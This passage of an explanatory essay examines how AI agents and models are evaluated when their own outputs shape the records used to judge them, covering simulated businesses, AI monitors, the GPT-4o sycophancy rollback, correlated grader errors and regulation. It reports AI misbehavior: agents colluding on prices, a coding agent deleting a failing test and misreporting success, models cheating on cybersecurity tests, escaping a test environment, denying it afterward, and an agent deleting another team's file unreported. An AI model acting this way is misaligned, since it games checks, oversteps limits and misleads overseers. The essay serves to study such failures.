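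Neither business appears to be doing well. An SFGate reporter who visited the San Francisco shop found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days in November 2026, and that on many days the AI model cost as much to run as the café took in revenue, or more. Location, novelty and prices could explain much of this, so these results don't clearly show how well the agents order. Low sales also make it hard to learn from mistakes, because a café that averages eight sales a day will make five or fewer on about one day in five by chance.

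### A simulated year with a vending machine

Simulations make it easier to compare agents because every model starts with the same business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread delivery schedules. A harder version covers a full year and adds unreliable suppliers and refund requests. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

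Claude Opus 5 started with $500 and averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times as much, though this figure doesn't come from a person actually playing. Without such an estimate, the agent's result would probably look very good, and nobody would suspect that it was missing most of the available profit.

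When several agents compete, their sales also depend on how the others react. In a round with three models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, TechFeed reports. An agent's sales forecast would have been too high if it assumed that the agreement would last, however accurately it modeled customers.

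### Forecasting contests

Weak results in business don't mean AI is bad at forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems and people predict real events, and scores their predictions once the outcomes are known.

Questions in forecasting contests generally concern events that the forecaster doesn't influence, so each forecast can be checked against an independent outcome. But an agent that places a shop's orders influences the sales it predicts. If it orders 80 units when demand is either 80 or 120, the shop will sell exactly 80 in both cases, and a perfect sales forecast would be 80. Getting better at predicting recorded sales therefore wouldn't help the agent detect unmet demand.

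A good score in such a contest is evidence that AI systems can weigh information about the world. A test of whether these systems can manage stock would have to let their orders limit how much demand they see, then score them on the full demand, known only to the testers. The vending simulation comes closer, but it also tests negotiation, memory and pricing, so its scores don't show how much an agent loses because of hidden demand.

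### Companies that use the same model

Individual mistakes matter less to a supplier if they cancel out. Suppose 20 shops each misjudge their weekly order, with a standard deviation of 10 units. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the error in their combined order is

10 × √(20 + 380ρ).

This is about 45 units if the errors are independent, 76 if their correlation is 0.1, and 200 if all the shops make the same error. If companies that buy the same model make similar errors, their suppliers will see larger swings, even if each company's agent is no worse than the planner it replaced.

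Some evidence suggests that copies of a model share weaknesses. The AI agent acting as Claudius's chief executive was supposed to stop Claudius from giving money away, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic thinks the two agents had similar blind spots because they ran on the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that people's order quantities varied widely, while even the strongest models they tested kept repeating a few values. This evidence is indirect because the experiment compared models with people and did not compare errors between companies.

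Agents that share a model can still place different orders. Long and colleagues ran the same model repeatedly, and costs still varied widely between runs. Some of that variation would cancel out across companies, but a shared tendency to ignore goods in transit would not. Buying models from different vendors might not remove that tendency, since Jiang and colleagues found it in both DeepSeek and GPT models.

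The larger claim, that whole industries will overorder together because they use the same AI, is still conjecture. Nobody seems to have measured this in real companies, and simultaneous errors wouldn't be enough to prove it. For example, Target and several rivals built up stock in the same quarter of 2022, which a shift in what customers wanted can explain. Researchers could start by giving agents identical sales records with part of the demand hidden, then testing whether errors match more closely among agents built on the same model than among agents built on different ones.

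## Overseeing AI systems that shape their own records

An agent that orders sandwiches leaves some evidence it can't easily change, such as the leftovers in the bin and the cash in the till. AI systems that refuse loans, answer customers or write software may leave nothing similar to count, and the people who oversee them often judge them by records that the systems' own decisions helped to create. These people can use several lessons from inventory, though some need changing first.

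### Rejected applicants and blocked payments

Fybish and Susnjak point out that if a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, its later data may include only the loans it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a name from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from, and here the bank's decisions determine which applicants have one.

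A bank learns less from refusing a loan than a shop learns from selling out, because the shop at least knows the minimum demand. When a bank refuses 30 of 100 applicants and 7 of the other 70 default, its records look the same whether all 30 would have repaid or all would have defaulted. If it had lent to all 100 on the same terms, the default rate could have been anywhere from 7% to 37%.

The approved loans can mislead the bank too. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant its model rates as risky. The higher payments then help cause the default that the model predicted.

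A blocked card payment leaves slightly more evidence, because some honest customers call to complain. Others use a different card, so the bank can't assume that every block without a complaint prevented fraud.

A retailer can test a low forecast by ordering extra stock, often for a few dollars. Lending to randomly chosen applicants who look risky costs a bank far more, and a default also harms the borrower. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a cheaper test that uses differences between human decision-makers. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random. A lenient officer approves 90 of every 100 applicants, and 18 of them default. A strict officer approves 70, and 10 default. The bank can take the lenient officer's 90 loans, let the model reject the 20 it rates riskiest, and count the defaults among the remaining 70. If 7 defaulted, the model has done better than the strict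 officer with the same number of approvals.

The bank still can't learn anything about the 10 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused, just as a shop can't see demand above the most it has stocked. The bank also can't run this test if it replaces all its officers with one model, because the method needs some decisions that are more lenient than the model's.

### Alarms that nobody raised

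Companies that monitor AI agents have a similar gap in their records. In one common arrangement, a second AI model reads the agent's logs and flags suspicious behavior for a person to check. The person then learns which alarms were false, but not what the monitor missed.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score without doing the task properly. The auditors also raised about three false alarms for every two real catches. They detected only 71% to 81% of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, and all the sandbagging cases were synthetic.

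Researchers can calculate such detection rates when they know which logs contain misbehavior, but a company usually doesn't know. Suppose its monitor flags 5,000 of 20,000 logs, and 2,000 of those contain misbehavior. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, staff read 300 of the other 15,000 logs, chosen at random, and find none. The true rate of misbehavior in the unflagged logs could easily be as high as 1%, or 150 cases, so the monitor may have caught every case or only 93% of them.

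This is still much better than having no estimate, and it is cheaper than testing a forecast with extra stock, because the logs already exist and staff only have to read them. But if staff spend all their time on the 3,000 false alarms, they won't read any of the others.

### Ratings that train and judge the same model

Developers can collect opinions from everyone who uses a chatbot, but these are a flawed substitute for missing outcomes. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

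OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions. OpenAI judges such tests partly by the same kind of ratings.

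An example with invented figures shows how flattery can pass both stages. Suppose users ask 100 questions and hold a mistaken belief in 20 of them. They give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that agree with them and 40% of answers that correct them. A model that corrects every mistake gets 64 + 8 = 72 thumbs-up. A model that always agrees gets 80. Training on ratings pushes the model toward agreement, and the A/B test then shows an 8-point improvement, although the new model gives 20 more wrong answers.

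The coat chain's discounts similarly raised the number by which the chain judged its forecast. Unlike the chain, though, OpenAI may have measured its update's effect on ratings correctly, because A/B tests normally assign users at random, like the holdouts a retailer can run in its stores. Random assignment can show that a change raised a score, but not whether a higher score is good for users.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company overruled them because its automated evaluations and the A/B test looked good. It had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, concluded by April 27 that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

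The ratings probably weren't the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. The company caught the problem within days because the change was sudden and obvious. Ten smaller updates, each making the model slightly more agreeable, might not have alarmed the testers, and every A/B test could have shown a gain.

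OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. This gives testers some of the authority Amazon's buyers lost when overriding the software became harder. The testers' impressions are less precise than ratings from thousands of users, but they don't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer.

### Counting how much people use AI

Employers can make the same mistake with their own staff. In September 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that AI generated about 40% of the company's daily code and that he wanted more than 50% by October. He added that people needed to review and understand the code. A figure like this measures adoption, and once managers set a target for it, an increase is weak evidence that the tools are useful.

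Suppose half of a company's staff use an AI assistant each week because they find it helpful. Management sets a target of 80% and checks it in performance reviews, and usage rises to 80%. The new users may include some who discovered that the assistant saves time and others who ask it one question a week to satisfy their manager. If the company then cites the 80% as proof that the assistant was worth buying, it is counting usage that its own target produced as evidence of the assistant's value. It could learn more by setting the target for only some teams, chosen at random, and comparing how much work teams finish with and without it.

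People's own estimates don't settle the matter either, because even experienced people can misjudge whether a tool is saving them time. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. They used early 2025 tools, which were much weaker than today's, so the trial is poor evidence of AI's current effect on productivity.

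When METR repeated the experiment, it had a problem with selective labels. Because the design required doing some tasks without AI, 30% to 50% of developers reported holding back tasks they didn't want to do that way, according to METR's February 2026 update. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the data would understate AI's benefits. A company that looked only at voluntary use could overstate them, because people choose AI for the jobs it does well.

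### When the grader makes the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one AI model to grade another's work because people can't read all of that work. The grades add independent evidence only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure would be about 33% if each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them independently and evenly. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A company therefore can't assume that a grader from another vendor is independent.

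Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A grader that accepts all the correct answers and catches 90% of the wrong ones will report 91% accuracy, when the true figure is 90%. But if the grader shares the model's false beliefs on 60 of the wrong answers, it will accept all 60. If it still catches 90% of the other 40, it will miss 64 errors in total and report 96.4% accuracy, although the true figure is still 90%.

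The same thing can happen when a model writes both a program and its tests. If the model wrongly treats delivery charges as refundable, it may write code that refunds them and a test that expects the refund, and the code will pass. The test would reveal the mistake only if a person or another system took the expected answer from the company's refund policy.

An agent can also improve its results by removing a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In about 2% of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it failed to convert. If a file has 17 tests and one fails, deleting that one raises the pass rate from 94% to 100%. A retailer's forecast accuracy rises in the same way when it stops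 selling the products it forecasts badly.

However, the deletion was easier to find than a lost sale, because the agent's log recorded it, along with reasoning in which the agent mentioned the failing test. Someone who read only the final summary would have missed it.

### Training on a model's own output

A model's output can affect its later training data as well as its scores. When people publish AI-written text online and developers train new models on it, the new models learn partly from the old ones. Researchers have reached seemingly conflicting conclusions about this, mainly because they made different assumptions about how much real data remains.

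In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and after several rounds the text became nonsense. They called this model collapse. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

Rare content disappears by chance. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the successor can't learn about it from those sentences, and neither can any later version trained only on the successor's output.

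Keeping the old data limits how far such random errors can build up. Suppose each round estimates average demand from 100 records, the first 100 are real, and the model generates every later batch from its latest estimate. If the company discards the old records each time, every batch adds the same amount of random error, so after ten batches the variance of the estimate is ten times what it was after the first. If it keeps everything, the second batch is only half of the pool, the third a third, and so on. The variance is then multiplied by

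1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for a standard statistical model in 2024 and found that keeping the old data also prevented collapse in experiments with text and images.

Hardt considers a different source of error by assuming that each round has enough data to make random error negligible. A model trained entirely on its own output then keeps its original errors instead of collapsing. If a share λ of the new training data comes from the latest model and the rest is real, each round multiplies the distance between the model and the real data by λ. The model therefore moves steadily toward the real data, even if only a small share of the training data is real.

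Hardt also analyzes a pool that keeps everything. Suppose the initial pool and each new batch are the same size, and 10% of every new batch is real:

| Rounds of retraining | Original error left if only the newest batch is used | Original error left if the pool keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 66% |

Keeping old data protects a good starting model against random errors, but it makes a bad one much slower to correct because its mistakes stay in the data.

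Real data can still remove the original error if its share of the training data shrinks over time, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose developers train each model on the latest model's output plus some real data. If the real data makes up one half of the first training set, one third of the next, then one quarter, and so on, the error shrinks toward zero. If the shares are one quarter, one ninth, one sixteenth, and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

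These results apply to a retailer only if its data are independent of the model. In the example with demand of 80 or 120, a company that orders 80 could add new sales figures to its history forever and its forecast would stay at 80, even though those figures look like fresh real data. The equivalent of retained human text would be a protected set of records from weeks when the shelves were full, which the company would have to keep up to date.

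### What a rerun can and can't settle

An AI developer can save a model and give it the same input again, changing one detail at a time. This makes some kinds of feedback much easier to detect than they are for a shop, which can't repeat last Tuesday with 150 sandwiches on the shelf.

A tester can check for sycophancy, for example, by asking a model whether a business plan is sound, sometimes presenting the user as the plan's proud author and sometimes as a skeptical investor. If the verdict changes with the user, the model is responding to more than the plan, and the tester can see this without anyone's rating. Each version needs many runs because models vary from one run to the next, as the agents in the beer game did.

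Rerunning a model's decision can show what the model would do under different instructions, but not what would have happened as a result. For example, it can show that better instructions make an ordering agent order more, but not whether customers would have bought the extra units. Getting the same answer in many reruns shows only that the model is consistent, not that the answer is correct. A model might misread a contract's notice period as 30 days in all 100 runs. Similarly, a forecast can still be wrong when retraining no longer changes it.

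A company can often eventually check a sales or price forecast against its stock or accounts, as Target could with unsold televisions and Zillow could with resale prices. But if an AI system summarizes a 200-page contract and leaves out an important clause, nobody may notice unless the parties end up in a dispute. Software falls in between, because a crash is obvious but a security hole may go unnoticed for years.

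A company can measure a model's errors by mixing cases with known answers into its ordinary work. A law firm might include contracts that its lawyers have already checked, without marking them as tests. If the model misses 5% of important clauses and each contract has one, the firm would see no errors in 20 test contracts 36% of the time. With 60 contracts, that falls to about 5%. As with store audits, the main cost is the checkers' time, and if the lawyers made mistakes, some of the known answers will be wrong.

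### Tests that the agent can influence

Even a test with known answers can mislead if the agent can get the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

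Simpler cheating is common. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks under ordinary instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the testing system. Earlier audits found much less cheating. One by NIST, the American standards institute, found it in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark.

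Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The models that cheated also shifted from searching the web toward probing the testing system. Stricter instructions appeared to increase cheating in four models. The 1,518 runs work out to one per combination of model, task and instruction, so chance could explain some of those four increases, though hardly the overall decline.

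Asking the model afterwards what it did isn't a reliable check. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Stockouts and markdowns can distort a sales record without anyone intending it, but an AI agent that looks for a test's answer key is trying to raise its score. Testers therefore have to protect the test as well as choose the right measure. They can withhold internet access, keep answers off the machine the agent uses, and read the agent's log before accepting the score.

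### Outside testing

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own evaluations, as InternetUA notes. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing an alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes every result.

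*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking test that puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. If the company had measured only the space freed, the agent would have looked successful.

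| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but with a few hundred runs, a single run could account for the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%. A company whose agents do different work from that in these scenarios may also see different rates.

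Private questions provide nearly independent evidence, because a developer can't train a model on questions it hasn't seen. But this independence may weaken over time, because developers can see which kinds of behavior Gray Swan measures and train their models on similar tasks. That would be welcome if the models cheated less everywhere, but the published score could improve more than behavior elsewhere does. To prevent this, Gray Swan would have to keep writing new scenarios.

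Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. This helps because any fixed test can find only the problems its writers thought of. As a security company, Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject, so it is useful that other organizations, including government institutes, run their own tests.

### What the rules require

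The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops directly. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after going on the market or into use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures to address any such loops.

This rule doesn't cover ordinary stock forecasting, because the Act doesn't list it as a high-risk use. The list does include software that screens job applicants or judges whether a person is creditworthy. It exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the rule can cover a bank's loan model but not the model that blocks card payments. The rule probably doesn't cover software that calculates how many workers a warehouse needs, but the list includes software that assigns tasks based on each worker's behavior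 or personal traits.

Covering only systems that continue to learn leaves another gap. One of the Act's recitals describes these as systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. A company that retrains a model by hand every few months could argue that it doesn't have such a system, although the feedback would be the same. A model that never changes can also distort the records people use to judge it, like the hospital model whose predictions led doctors to withhold radiotherapy. Other parts of the Act, such as its requirements for human oversight and monitoring after launch, may still help in these cases.

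The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Companies should check the Act's current text before relying on the original date.

American bank regulators take a broader but much softer approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends "outcomes analysis" (comparing a model's output with what happened) and "effective challenge" (criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get the model changed). Some of Amazon's documents proposed taking this kind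 of influence away from its warehouse managers, who had the knowledge.

The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Its description of outcomes analysis doesn't mention that a model may affect the outcome. If a bank's high interest rates caused the defaults it had predicted, the bank could find that its predictions matched the defaults and conclude that its model was sound.

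The guidance is more useful on shared errors. It advises banks to consider risk across all their models together, including any reliance on common data, assumptions or methods. It also recommends monitoring models bought from vendors, even when the vendor won't disclose how they work.

But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, leaving banks to choose suitable controls for them. OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, addresses some of what the guidance leaves out. It covers banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and has sections on human control, testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. A bank that used one AI model to approve loans and another to check the approvals would need to show that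 the second model could catch the first one's mistakes, and the bank couldn't show this from the approved loans alone.
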